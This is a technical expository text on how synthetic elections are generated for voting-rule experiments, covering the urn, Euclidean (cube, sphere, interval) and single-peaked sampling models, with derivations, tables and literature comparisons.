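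One such measure is the sum of the squared shares of the rankings, which is the chance that two randomly chosen voters cast the same ballot. Fishburn and Gehrlein (1980), in *Social homogeneity and Condorcet's paradox*, studied it for three candidates. They found that a higher sum guarantees fewer cycles only under a restriction called dual culture, in which each ranking is as common as its reverse. Without that restriction, one electorate can have a cycle while another with the same sum does not. For example, the sum is 1/3 whenever the ballots split equally among three rankings. There is a cycle if those rankings are A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, but A beats both rivals if they are A > B > C, A > C > B and B > A > C.

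For the urn model with three candidates, the chance of a cycle can be calculated from the shares of the six rankings. It depends on three differences: the share of A > B > C minus that of C > B > A, the share of B > C > A minus that of A > C > B, and the share of C > A > B minus that of B > A > C. A cycle occurs exactly when the three differences have the same sign and each is smaller in size than the other two combined. For example, shares of 40%, 35% and 25% for A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B produce a cycle, while shares of 60%, 25% and 15% do not.

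Averaging over the random shares gives the following results for very large electorates.

| α | Expected sum of squared shares | Chance of a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (impartial culture) | 0.17 | 8.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 7.2% |
| 1/6 (anonymous culture) | 0.29 | 6.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.7% |

Cycles become rarer as α grows because one difference is increasingly likely to exceed the other two combined. The effect is similar with only three voters and three candidates, where the chance of a cycle, 1/(18(1 + α)(1 + 2α)), falls from 5.6% at α = 0 to 0.9% at α = 1.

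With more candidates, a large α still limits how often an election lacks a Condorcet winner. If one ranking has a majority of the votes, its top candidate beats every other candidate head-to-head. At α = 1, this happens in at least 69% of large elections, so at most 31% have no Condorcet winner, however many candidates run. At α = 0.1, such majorities are too rare to have this effect.

### Values used in practice

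In their guide, Boehmer and colleagues found 20 papers that used the urn model. These papers typically set α to 10/m!, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. As the table of extra balls shows, α = 10/m! produces strong copying with three candidates and almost none with ten.

Faliszewski and colleagues advise using α = 1 "consciously", because it generates very particular elections. They note that researchers often choose this value, and that one group recognised how strongly it correlates the votes and modified the model. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2013), in *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation*, chose 0.05 when they tested algorithms for electing committees, because they felt that the much higher values in earlier studies led to "much too strong correlation". If 100 voters cast only five different ballots, a committee that contains the top choice from each ballot gives every voter their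 favourite candidate, so the election is an almost trivial test of how well a rule represents voters.

Some papers, especially those that draw maps of elections, pick a new α for each election from a Gamma distribution with shape 0.8 and scale 1. The draws vary widely but tend to produce strong copying. Half exceed 0.5, 28% exceed 1, and only 16% are below 0.1. A typical election of 100 voters generated this way has about eight blocs or fewer. Boehmer and colleagues recommend fairly low values of α for generating realistic elections.

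### Preset blocs and several districts

In the standard urn, the number of blocs and their sizes vary from election to election. In *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014), Meir, Lev and Rosenschein fix both in advance to represent a society with a few large homogeneous groups. They give each of k chosen rankings 1/(k + 1) of the urn, and all other rankings share the remaining 1/(k + 1). They use k = 2 and k = 3 to study strategic voting. With k = 2, each bloc has about a third of the voters, and the last third vote almost at random.

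This version has two side effects when the preset rankings are random. With two blocs, any two candidates that the blocs rank in opposite orders nearly tie, because the blocs cancel out and the remaining voters split almost evenly. With three blocs and three candidates, there are 20 ways to choose three different rankings, and two of them form a cycle, so one large election in ten has a majority cycle, slightly more than under impartial culture.

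Pritchard and Wilson extend the urn to parliamentary elections with many districts. They point out that two simple approaches give unrealistic results. If the districts are independent, a party with 55% of the national vote wins close to 55% of the seats. If the model ignores district boundaries, the party typically wins every seat.

Their model has one urn per district, and each ball represents a vote for one party rather than a ranking. At each step, the program picks a district at random. With probability p it draws a ball from another district's urn, and otherwise it draws from the chosen district's own urn. It puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour to the chosen district's urn. So p controls how much voters copy people in other districts.

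Pritchard and Wilson ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, mostly with 100 districts. When two parties each started with one ball in every district and p = 0, a party's share of a district's vote was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. With p = 0.2, district results moved closer to the national average, but the number of seats a party won varied more because many districts changed hands together. With p = 1, one party often won every seat even though the vote was close.

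They compared the results with the cube law, an old rule of thumb for two-party systems with single-member districts. It implies that a party near 50% gains about three percentage points of seats for each extra point of the vote. The simulated gain was 1.5 points for p = 0, 2.6 for p = 0.1 and 4.8 for p = 0.2, so a value of p slightly above 0.1 matches the rule.

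## Square, cube and sphere models: voters and candidates as points

Euclidean models place voters and candidates as points in a space, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Voters who are close together cast similar ballots, so unlike the urn model, these models produce near copies of ballots as well as identical ones.

### The procedure

A program draws one point for each candidate and one for each voter, usually uniformly from the same region. It then ranks the candidates for each voter from nearest to farthest. The region can be an interval, a square, a cube or a d-dimensional cube, in which a point is a list of d numbers between −1 and 1. Some programs use numbers between 0 and 1 instead, which gives the same rankings because rankings depend only on which distances are longer.

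In the other common version, all points lie on a circle or the surface of a sphere. To pick a point, the program draws a normally distributed number for each coordinate, then divides every coordinate by the drawn point's distance from the origin.

Here is a small election in the square, with four candidates and two voters. The cells give squared distances, which rank the candidates in the same order as the distances. For example, voter 1 and candidate A are 1.1 apart horizontally and 0.1 vertically, so the squared distance is 1.21 + 0.01 = 1.22.

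| | A (−0.6, 0.5) | B (0.1, −0.2) | C (0.8, 0.4) | D (−0.3, −0.9) | Ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (0.5, 0.6) | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 2.89 | C > B > A > D |
| Voter 2 (−0.4, −0.3) | 0.68 | 0.26 | 1.93 | 0.37 | B > D > A > C |

The two ballots order four of the six pairs differently.

Averaged over all placements of the candidates, each voter is equally likely to cast any ranking, as in the urn model. Ballots resemble each other because all voters rank the same candidate points. Once those points are fixed, the ballots are independent.

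In their guide to experiments, Boehmer and colleagues found 25 papers that used Euclidean models for ranked ballots. Of these, 18 used two dimensions, 12 used one, and a few used as many as 20.

### Issues as dimensions

In political science, each dimension stands for an issue, and a point's coordinates are a person's positions on the issues. One-dimensional models often use the left–right spectrum, and economists and political scientists have used models of this kind since the first half of the twentieth century. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, date the modern study of spatial models to James Enelow and Melvin Hinich, who developed the spatial theory of voting in the 1980s. Szufa and colleagues also cite Enelow and Hinich for the Euclidean model.

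Psychologists developed the same model independently. Clyde Coombs introduced it in 1950 as "unfolding", a way to recover a hidden scale from people's rankings of objects. Folding a line at a person's position puts the objects on it in that person's order of preference, and the analyst has to unfold it again. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), Bennett and Hays extended the method to several dimensions in 1960. The psychologists wanted to infer points from given rankings, whereas a simulation generates rankings from points.

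### How many rankings one election can contain

In a Euclidean election, the positions of the candidates rule out most of the m! rankings.

For two candidates in the plane, the points equally far from both form a line, the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them. Voters prefer the candidate on their side of this line. Zaslavsky (2010), in *Perpendicular dissections of space*, explains that the bisectors of all pairs together cut the space into regions, and that each region corresponds to exactly one ranking, so the number of possible rankings equals the number of regions.

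On a line, the bisector of two candidates is the midpoint between them. Ten candidates have 45 midpoints, which cut the line into 46 pieces, so one election can contain at most 46 different rankings. With four candidates in the order A, B, C, D, there are six midpoints and seven rankings. *Characterization of Rankings Generated by Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Kamiya and Takemura, 2002) lists the rankings for one placement, from left to right: ABCD, BACD, BCAD, BCDA, CBDA, CDBA and DCBA. Each differs from the next by one swap. If the midpoint of B and C lies to the left of the midpoint of A and D, the fourth ranking is CBAD instead of BCDA, so no single election on a line can contain both.

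When three candidates in the plane are not on one line, the three perpendicular bisectors between pairs of candidates meet at the centre of the circle through the candidates. The bisectors therefore divide the plane into six regions, one for each possible ranking. Three lines that cross at three different points would form seven regions.

Smith (2014), in *D-dimensional orderings and Stirling numbers*, gives a short proof of the general count by adding candidates one at a time. A new candidate in the plane, joining m others, brings m new bisectors. The old bisectors cut each new one into as many pieces as m candidates cut a line, which is m(m − 1)/2 + 1. Each piece splits one old region in two. The new bisectors meet each other only on old ones, so they never split the same region twice. If R(m, d) is the number of rankings for m candidates in d dimensions, then

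R(m + 1, d) = R(m, d) + m × R(m, d − 1).

In the plane, going from three candidates to four raises the maximum number of rankings voters can have from 6 to 6 + 3 × 4 = 18, out of 24 possible. Going from nine to ten raises it from 583 to 583 + 9 × 37 = 916.

The same numbers are sums of Stirling numbers of the first kind. The Stirling number s(m, k), taken without its sign, counts the ways to rearrange m objects so that the rearrangement consists of k cycles. In d dimensions,

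R(m, d) = s(m, m) + s(m, m − 1) + … + s(m, m − d).

For ten candidates, the first four terms are 1, 45, 870 and 9,450, giving running totals of 46 for one dimension, 916 for two and 10,366 for three. Researchers usually credit the formula to Good and Tideman (1977), in *Stirling numbers and a geometric structure from voting theory*. Zaslavsky found an oversight in their proof but confirmed the number with his own. The credit may belong to Bennett and Hays, since Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues (2025) trace the count back to them in *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences*.

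When the points lie on a sphere, every bisector passes through the centre, so the bisectors create fewer regions. On a circle, the 45 bisectors of ten candidates cut the circumference into 90 arcs. Smith's second formula, for rankings along a direction, gives the number of regions in higher dimensions.

| Dimensions | Rankings of 10 candidates, voters anywhere in the space | Voters and candidates on a circle or sphere |
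|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | – |
| 2 | 916 | 90 |
| 3 | 10,366 | 1,742 |
| 5 | 342,964 | 128,288 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 (all) | 3,628,800 (all) |

The middle column gives an upper limit for elections in the square and the cube, because some regions may lie outside them. The limit grows much more slowly than m!. For 100 candidates in the plane it is about 12 million, while 100! has 158 digits.

The candidates' positions determine which rankings are possible, even when the number of possible rankings stays the same. In the worked example, B lies inside the triangle formed by A, C and D. At least one corner of a triangle is always farther from a voter than a point inside it, so no voter can rank B last. The six rankings that put B last are the only ones missing. If no candidate were inside the triangle formed by the other three, each of them could come last, and a different set of six rankings would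 be missing.

### An election that does not fit in the plane

Some elections cannot arise in the square. Dvořák and colleagues use an example that goes back to Bogomolnaia and Laslier, with three voters and eight candidates. One candidate, X, comes fifth on every ballot. Each of the other seven beats X on a different set of ballots. Three of them beat X on one ballot each, three on two ballots each and one on all three.

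The candidates that a voter prefers to X lie inside the circle centered on that voter that passes through X. The three voters' circles therefore all pass through X, and three such circles divide the plane into at most seven parts. One part lies outside all three circles, and a candidate there would not beat X on any ballot. Only six parts remain for seven candidates who each need a separate part, so points in the plane cannot represent this election.

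Any election fits if there are enough dimensions. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* notes that n dimensions are enough for n voters, and m − 1 for m candidates. Deciding whether an election fits in the plane is, in general, harder than any problem in NP unless two complexity classes are equal. But searching for the eight-candidate pattern and similar obstacles settles most cases quickly. At least 91.5% of the elections in PrefLib, a public library of real preference data, do not fit in the plane, though a single odd ballot is enough to rule out an exact fit.

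### Why majority cycles vanish on the square

In a large election on a square or cube, the candidate nearer the centre wins every head-to-head contest. The proof requires only that voters be distributed symmetrically about the centre, meaning a voter is as likely to be at any point x as at its mirror image −x.

Put the centre at the origin. Let A be at point a and B at point b, let r_A and r_B be their distances from the centre, and suppose that A is nearer, so r_A < r_B. Comparing the squared distances from x to a and b shows that a voter at x prefers B exactly when

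x · (b − a) > (r_B² − r_A²)/2,

where the dot product on the left multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. The right side is positive because B is farther out. If the voter at x prefers B, the left side is therefore positive too. At the mirror point −x, the left side changes sign and becomes negative, so a voter there prefers A.

At most one of two voters at mirror-image points can prefer B, and both prefer A if they are close enough to the centre. A voter is equally likely to be at either point of a pair, so each voter prefers A with probability above one half. A therefore wins in a large electorate, for the same reason as in the Mallows model.

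The majorities then rank the candidates by distance from the centre, so there is no cycle and the most central candidate is the Condorcet winner. In the worked example, the squared distances from the centre are 0.05 for B, 0.61 for A, 0.80 for C and 0.90 for D. In a very large electorate, B beats A with 68% of the vote, A beats C with 53.4% and C beats D with 51.9%, based on the areas on each side of the bisectors.

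Small electorates can still deviate from this order. With 100 voters, D would beat C about one time in three, and several such upsets can create a cycle. But on a line, cycles never occur if the number of voters is odd. For any two candidates, a majority of voters are on the same side of the midpoint as the middle voter, so the majority always agrees with the middle voter's ballot, whether or not the distribution is symmetric. *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements* notes that the absence of cycles is a well-known property of Coombs's model.

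The proof works for candidates from any distribution, but in two or more dimensions it relies on the voters' symmetry. Suppose the candidates A, B and C form an equilateral triangle and the voters form three tight camps of equal size. One camp is near A but slightly towards B, one is near B but slightly towards C, and one is near C but slightly towards A. Their ballots are A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, which produce a majority cycle however many voters there are.

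### Every contest on a sphere tends to a tie

On a circle or sphere, all candidates are equally far from the centre, so r_A = r_B and the right side of the inequality is zero. Of two voters at opposite points, exactly one prefers A to B. Every head-to-head contest therefore approaches a tie as the electorate grows, as it does under impartial culture.

Two voters at opposite points of a sphere rank the candidates in exactly reverse order. Each candidate is therefore expected to get as many last places as first places, as many second-to-last places as second places, and so on, so each candidate's average position tends towards the middle of the ballot.

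Because the contests are so close, majority cycles do not vanish. With three candidates on a circle, the bisectors cut the circumference into six arcs whose lengths depend on the angles of the triangle that the candidates form. In a large electorate, the three margins of victory are approximately normal, with correlations that depend on the same angles. The chance of a cycle is 8.77% if the triangle is equilateral, the same as under impartial culture, and falls to zero as the triangle flattens. Averaged over all triangles, it is 1/16, or 6.25%, which happens to be the figure for the anonymous culture. On spheres with many dimensions, random points are nearly equally far apart, so almost every triangle is close to equilateral and the chance approaches 8.77%.

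### Why cubes differ from spheres

The difference between a cube and a sphere persists however many dimensions they have. To see why, expand the squared distance between a voter at v and a candidate at c. It equals the voter's squared distance from the centre, minus 2v · c, plus the candidate's squared distance from the centre. The first part is the same for all candidates, so it does not affect the voter's ranking. The other two parts form the voter's score for the candidate, and lower scores are better:

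score = (candidate's squared distance from the centre) − 2v · c.

The first term is the same for every voter and favors central candidates. The second depends on whether the voter and candidate lie in the same direction from the center.

In a cube, each coordinate is a random number between −1 and 1, and its square has a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45. Each coordinate therefore adds 4/45 to the variance of the shared term and 4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, or 20/45, to the variance of the other term. The shared term accounts for 4/24, or one sixth, of the total variance. This fraction is the same in any number of dimensions because adding dimensions increases both variances in the same proportion.

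With many dimensions, each score is a sum of many small independent terms, so the scores are approximately normal. The scores that two typical voters give to the same candidates have a correlation of 1/6. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Two voters order a pair of candidates differently when their score differences for the pair have opposite signs, which happens with probability arccos(1/6)/π, or 44.7%.

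On a sphere, the shared term is constant and drops out, so the average disagreement is exactly 50%. This is why sphere elections are near uniformity on the map of elections, where Szufa and colleagues found them close to impartial culture by positionwise distance.

On an interval, two voters disagree about two candidates when the midpoint between the candidates falls between the voters, which happens with probability 5/12.

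| In a very large electorate | Interval | Cube with many dimensions | Circle or sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of candidates on which two random voters disagree | 41.7% | 44.7% | 50% |
| Winner's share in a typical (median) head-to-head contest | 64.6% | 61.8% | 50% |
| Agreement index | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0 |

Going from one dimension to many changes these figures much less than replacing the cube with a sphere. Szufa and colleagues included cubes with up to 20 dimensions and found that they produce fairly similar elections, except for the interval. Interval elections differ more from the others and closely resemble those from one of the single-peaked samplers.

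Like a Mallows election, a cube election has a central ranking, which orders the candidates from nearest to farthest from the middle of the cube. With many dimensions, the average ballot disagrees with that ranking on 37% of candidate pairs, as in a Mallows election with a norm-φ of about 0.73. Unlike in a Mallows election, voters who are close together in the cube deviate from the central ranking in similar ways.

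As the dimension grows, the level of disagreement varies less from one pair of voters to another. On an interval, voters at opposite ends have completely opposite ballots, while neighbours agree on nearly everything. In a 20-dimensional cube, few voters are close to each other or directly opposed, and about two thirds of voter pairs disagree on between 39% and 51% of the candidate pairs. Similarly, on a circle, the expected disagreement between two voters grows in proportion to the angle between them, from 0% for neighbours to 100% for opposites, but on a sphere with many dimensions it is close to 50% for nearly all pairs. The results of an experiment about factions or like-minded groups therefore depend on the dimension, even if the average agreement hardly changes.

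### Other ways to place the points

Uniform distributions are a convention rather than a finding about voters. The decomposition of the score shows how much another choice can matter. If coordinates are independent and have mean zero, the shared term's part of the variance is

Var(c²) / (Var(c²) + 4 × E(v²) × E(c²)),

where c and v are one coordinate of a candidate and of a voter, and E stands for the mean. For points from a normal distribution, with candidates and voters equally spread, this gives 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3, twice as much as in a cube.

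Candidates and voters can also come from different distributions. If the candidates' coordinates have k times the standard deviation of the voters', the fraction is k²/(k² + 2). The last column applies to many dimensions.

| Distribution of the points | Shared part of the variance | Pairs on which two voters disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0 | 50% |
| Normal, candidates half as spread out as voters | 1/9 | 46% |
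| Cube | 1/6 | 45% |
| Normal, equal spread | 1/3 | 39% |
| Normal, candidates twice as spread out | 2/3 | 27% |
| Normal, candidates ten times as spread out | 0.98 | 6% |

The spread of the candidates relative to that of the voters acts much like the dispersion parameter in the Mallows model. When voters are close together and candidates are far apart, all voters have nearly the same distances to the candidates and the election approaches identity. When candidates are close together and voters are far apart, the part of preference shared by all voters vanishes and the election approaches uniformity. Drawing voters and candidates from the same cube fixes one point on this scale.

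Even the shape of a solid region matters. In a solid ball, the shared part is 1/(d + 5). That equals the cube's 1/6 in one dimension, where both are intervals, but falls to 1/10 in five dimensions and 1/25 in twenty. Most of the volume of a ball with many dimensions lies close to its surface, so an election there resembles one on a sphere. A cube's corners keep the candidates' distances from the centre more varied.

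To model a divided society, researchers place voters in clusters. McCune and Wilson used 4,001 voters and three candidates, and drew the positions of both from a single normal distribution or from an equal mixture of two, centred at −1 and 1. The standard deviation within each cluster ranged from 0.25 to 0.70, and smaller values meant more polarisation. In another version, 60% of the voters belonged to the left cluster. For two dimensions, they drew each coordinate from one of these distributions.

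The average disagreement between voters can fail to show polarisation, as it does on a line when the camps are tightest, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Half of all candidate pairs have one member from each camp, and voters from opposite camps disagree on nearly all of these. They also disagree on about half of the remaining pairs, which makes 75% in total. Voters in the same camp disagree on only about 10%. The average over all pairs of voters is 42%, almost the same as on the uniform interval, which has no camps.

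In the clustered models, the centre of the electorate may be almost empty. With two equal camps, the voters are still symmetric about the midpoint, so in a large electorate the candidate closest to it wins every head-to-head contest, even though hardly any voters are there. With the 60–40 split on a line, the middle voter belongs to the left camp and is about one standard deviation from that camp's centre, towards the other camp. The Condorcet winner is the candidate nearest to that voter.

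Such choices affect results. McCune and Wilson studied how often instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, elects the weakest candidate by some other measure. Under most models the chance was at most 5%, and only extreme polarisation made it much larger.

All of these versions assume that only position matters. A candidate can be popular with everyone only by standing near the centre, so the models cannot represent a candidate whom voters of all camps trust because of experience or honesty. Voters also make no mistakes and all weigh every issue equally. An experimenter could relax each assumption, for example by adding a bonus to some candidates' scores or stretching one axis, but every change adds a parameter to choose.

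The literature gives little guidance on these choices. Boehmer and colleagues report that most experiments use a uniform cube, and that normal distributions and spheres appear only occasionally. Szufa and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of the points is a parameter, but they used only simple uniform distributions and concluded that recommending others needs further study. For experiments that aim at realistic elections in general, Boehmer and colleagues suggest two or more dimensions, such as the five-dimensional cube. This advice covers the dimension, which affects average agreement only slightly, but not the relative spread of voters and candidates, which can move an election almost anywhere between uniformity and identity.

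## Single-peaked votes: two samplers with different results

Single-peaked models use only the candidates' left-to-right order, whereas models in which voters rank candidates by distance along a line also depend on the candidates' exact positions. The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948 for one-dimensional issues, such as the political spectrum or the level of a tax.

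### An order without distances

Suppose the people in an office rank five temperatures: 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 degrees. A voter whose favourite is 20 likes the options on each side less the further they are from 20. In general, a ballot is single-peaked with respect to a left-to-right order of the candidates, called the societal axis, if its top t candidates form an unbroken stretch of that axis for every t.

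The ballot 20 > 22 > 24 > 18 > 16 passes this test, even though 18 is closer to 20 than 24 is. The definition doesn't restrict how a voter ranks options on opposite sides of the favourite. The ballot 20 > 24 > 22 > 18 > 16 fails because its top two options skip 22.

An election is single-peaked if some axis fits all of its ballots. Lackner and Lackner recall a test by Ballester and Haeringer that does not require finding the axis. An election is single-peaked exactly when it avoids two patterns:

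- Three voters each rank a different one of the same three candidates below the other two. Whichever of the three stands in the middle of the axis, one voter ranks it below both its neighbours.
- Two voters rank A, B and C in opposite orders, with B in the middle, and both prefer a fourth candidate D to B. B must then stand between A and C on the axis. Wherever D stands, one of the two voters ranks B below candidates on both sides.

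For a given axis of m candidates, there are 2^(m−1) single-peaked ballots, because the last place must go to one of the two ends of the axis, the next-to-last to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on until one candidate is left for first place. With ten candidates this gives 512 ballots. If the candidates also had fixed positions on a line and voters ranked them by distance, at most 46 of these ballots could occur.

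### A Condorcet winner every time

When an odd number of voters cast single-peaked ballots, there is always a Condorcet winner. If the voters are ordered by the positions of their favourites on the axis, the winner is M, the favourite of the middle voter. Every voter whose favourite is M or is to the right of M prefers M to any rival on the left, because M is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and the rival. These voters include the middle one and everyone further right, so they are a majority. The same argument works for rivals on the right.

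Majority cycles are impossible for the same reason. Ballots stay single-peaked when candidates are deleted, so any three candidates have a Condorcet winner among them and can't form a cycle. With an odd number of voters, the majorities therefore form a ranking, though it may not match any ballot. For example, on the axis A, B, C, D, the ballots B > C > D > A, B > A > C > D and C > B > A > D give the majority ranking B > C > A > D, which nobody cast. With an even number of voters, pairs can tie.

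Single-peaked elections are a poor test for several questions. All rules that always elect the Condorcet winner agree on them, and the Kemeny ranking is easy to find because it is the majority ranking. Electing the middle voter's favourite, M, is safe from strategic voting. A voter to the left of M can change the result only by reporting a favourite to the right of M, which moves the winner further from their own favourite.

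### From the bottom up or from the top down

Two samplers dominate the literature. Both shuffle the candidates into a random axis that all voters share, and then draw each ballot independently.

Walsh (2015), in *Generating Single Peaked Votes*, gives a method that makes all 2^(m−1) ballots equally likely. It fills the ballot from the bottom:

1. Toss a coin to choose the left or right end of the axis, and put that candidate last.
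2. Toss again to choose an end of the remaining stretch, and put that candidate in the lowest free place.
3. Repeat until one candidate is left, who goes first.

Each sequence of m − 1 tosses gives a different ballot, so every ballot has the probability 1/2^(m−1). (The pseudocode in the note has a slip. It returns an empty list when one candidate is left, which would drop the voter's favourite.)

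Vincent Conitzer used a different method in 2009, in a paper on learning people's preferences by asking them to compare candidates. It fills the ballot from the top:

1. Pick the favourite at random, with equal probability for every candidate.
2. Toss a coin to choose the nearest unranked candidate to the left or to the right, and put that candidate in the next place.
3. Repeat. Once the ballot has reached one end of the axis, add the remaining candidates in order without any more tosses.

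Walsh's sampler produces the ballot 18 > 20 > 22 > 16 > 24 with probability 1/16, like every other single-peaked ballot on five options. Conitzer's sampler picks 18 first with probability 1/5, and then three tosses must go right, right and left. Only 24 remains after that, so the probability is 1/5 × 1/8 = 1/40.

The general rule depends on where an end of the axis first appears on the ballot. If it appears in place k, Conitzer's sampler has made k − 1 tosses, and the ballot has the probability 1/(m × 2^(k−1)). Ballots that start at an end need no tosses at all. With three candidates on the axis A, B, C, the difference is already visible:

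| Ballot | Walsh | Conitzer |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| B > A > C | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| B > C > A | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| C > B > A | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The gap widens quickly with more candidates. With eight, Conitzer's sampler produces the axis or its exact reverse with probability 2/8, or 25%, and Walsh's does so with probability 2/128, or about 1.6%. Half of Walsh's ballots put the two end candidates in the last two places, compared with one in eight of Conitzer's. Walsh wrote his note to correct what he calls a common mistake in the literature about sampling these ballots uniformly.

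### Where each candidate lands

Boehmer and colleagues, in their work on expected frequency matrices, give both samplers' matrices as formulas. Number the candidates from 1 to m along the axis. Under Walsh's sampler, candidate j lands in place i with probability

[(m − i choose j − 1) + (m − i choose j − i)] / 2^(m−i+1),

where a binomial coefficient counts as zero if its lower number is negative or larger than its upper one. By the time the program fills place i, it has tossed m − i coins. If L of them removed a candidate from the left, the remaining stretch runs from candidate L + 1 to candidate L + i. Candidate j can take place i only as the left end of that stretch, when L = j − 1, or as the right end, when L = j − i, and the next toss has to choose that end.

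Conitzer's matrix follows from a neat fact. For any stretch of k neighbouring candidates that touches neither end of the axis, the chance that they fill the top k places is 1/m, whatever k is. Such a stretch can arise from either of two shorter ones, each with probability 1/m, and each time a coin toss has to go the right way, so the sum is again 1/m. For an even number of candidates and a candidate j in the left half, the probability of place i is

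- 1/m if i < j,
- (j + 1)/(2m) if i = j,
- 1/(2m) if j < i < m − j + 1,
- (m − j + 1)/(2m) if i = m − j + 1,
- 0 if i > m − j + 1.

The right half is the mirror image. (The theorem as printed states the last case as i + j > m, which overlaps with the case before it. The proof has the correct condition.)

The matrices below show percentages for eight candidates, A to H. Each column is for a candidate in the left half, and the mirror-image candidate in the right half has the same numbers.

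| Place | Walsh: A | B | C | D | Conitzer: A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.8 | 5.5 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2nd | 0.8 | 5.5 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 6.3 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 3rd | 1.6 | 7.8 | 17.2 | 23.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| 4th | 3.1 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 31.3 |
| 5th | 6.3 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 31.3 |
| 6th | 12.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 37.5 | 0 |
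| 7th | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 43.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8th | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both bottom rows, half of the voters put A last and half put H last. In the top rows, the first choices of Walsh's voters cluster around D and E, while those of Conitzer's voters are spread evenly across the candidates.

### A shared centre or two opposed wings

A typical Walsh ballot starts near the middle of the axis and works outwards on both sides. Szufa and colleagues describe such ballots as close to having a central order, as in the Mallows model, and find that Walsh elections land near some Mallows elections on their map. But D and E are equally popular, as are C and F, so no single ranking of the eight candidates stands out. Boehmer and colleagues, who introduced the four reference elections in 2021, find that Walsh elections lean towards stratification, because most voters put the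 middle candidates on top and the outer ones at the bottom.

In that paper, Conitzer elections tend towards antagonism. Voters whose favourites are near opposite ends of the axis cast nearly opposite ballots, and there are many such pairs when favourites are drawn uniformly.

Conitzer elections are also almost indistinguishable, by positionwise distance, from interval elections. The similarity comes from the pairwise contests. If the candidates are numbered 1 to m from left to right and a < b, voters whose favourite is a or further left prefer a to b, and those whose favourite is b or further right prefer b. The coin tosses split the voters with favourites in between evenly on average, so the expected share who prefer a is (a + b − 1)/(2m). The share is the same in an interval election where the m candidates are equally spaced and each is nearest to the same number of voters.

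The two models still differ in how they fill in each ballot. In an interval election, the candidates' positions determine whether all voters rank 18 or 22 next after 20, or at least which voters choose which. Under Conitzer's sampler, each voter decides by a separate coin toss. Random candidate positions also favour the end candidates, who on average get one and a half times as many first places as inner ones because they have no competitor on one side.

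Adding candidates affects the two samplers differently. With m candidates, the position of a Walsh voter's favourite depends on the number of heads in m − 1 coin tosses, so it is typically about √(m − 1)/2 places from the middle. That distance is 1.5 places with 10 candidates and about 5 with 100, which is a much smaller share of the longer axis.

| | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
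| Walsh: pairs on which two voters disagree | 23% | 7.5% |
| Conitzer: pairs on which two voters disagree | 43% | 42% |
| Walsh: favourites in the middle fifth of the axis | 49% | 96% |
| Conitzer: favourites in the middle fifth of the axis | 20% | 20% |

Boehmer and colleagues see the same drift in the matrices. The normalised positionwise distance between Walsh's matrix and identity falls from 0.44 with 10 candidates to 0.09 with 300, while the distance for Conitzer's matrix hardly changes. Adding candidates under Walsh's sampler therefore also makes the electorate more united. A Mallows model with a fixed φ has the same problem, but an experimenter can adjust φ to compensate, and Walsh's sampler has no such parameter.

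### Single-peaked by accident

Other models can produce single-peaked elections without any axis in their design. Lackner and Lackner calculated how often.

Under impartial culture the answer is almost never. An axis and its reverse allow the same ballots, so there are m!/2 axes to consider, and each allows 2^((m−1)n) lists of n ballots. Out of all (m!)ⁿ lists, the single-peaked share is therefore at most

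(m!/2) × (2^(m−1)/m!)ⁿ.

This is an upper bound, since it counts elections that fit several axes more than once. It becomes accurate as the number of voters grows, because a large single-peaked election usually contains both a ballot and its reverse, which together fit only one axis and its mirror image. For two voters, the exact probability that random ballots fit a common axis is (2m − 2 choose m − 1)/m!, which is 58% with five candidates and 1.3% with ten.

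With five candidates, the results depend heavily on the model. The figures for the two uniform models are upper bounds, and those for the other models are lower bounds.

| Model | 10 voters | 25 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | at most 0.00001% | practically zero |
| Impartial anonymous culture | at most 0.00008% | practically zero |
| Urn, α = 0.5 | at least 13% | at least 3% |
| Urn, α = 1 | at least 43% | at least 21% |
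| Mallows, φ = 0.3 | at least 2% | at least 0.006% |
| Mallows, φ = 0.1 | at least 59% | at least 26% |
| Mallows, φ = 0.05 | at least 86% | at least 70% |

The urn model produces single-peaked elections mainly because a few distinct ballots often fit a common axis. The proof for the Mallows model uses an axis that places the candidates of the central ranking alternately on either side of its favourite, so the ranking 1 > 2 > 3 > 4 > 5 gives the axis 4, 2, 1, 3, 5. Any two other candidates that are adjacent in the ranking are on opposite sides of the favourite, so swapping any one adjacent pair leaves the ballot single-peaked. When φ is tiny, few ballots differ from the central ranking by more than one swap.

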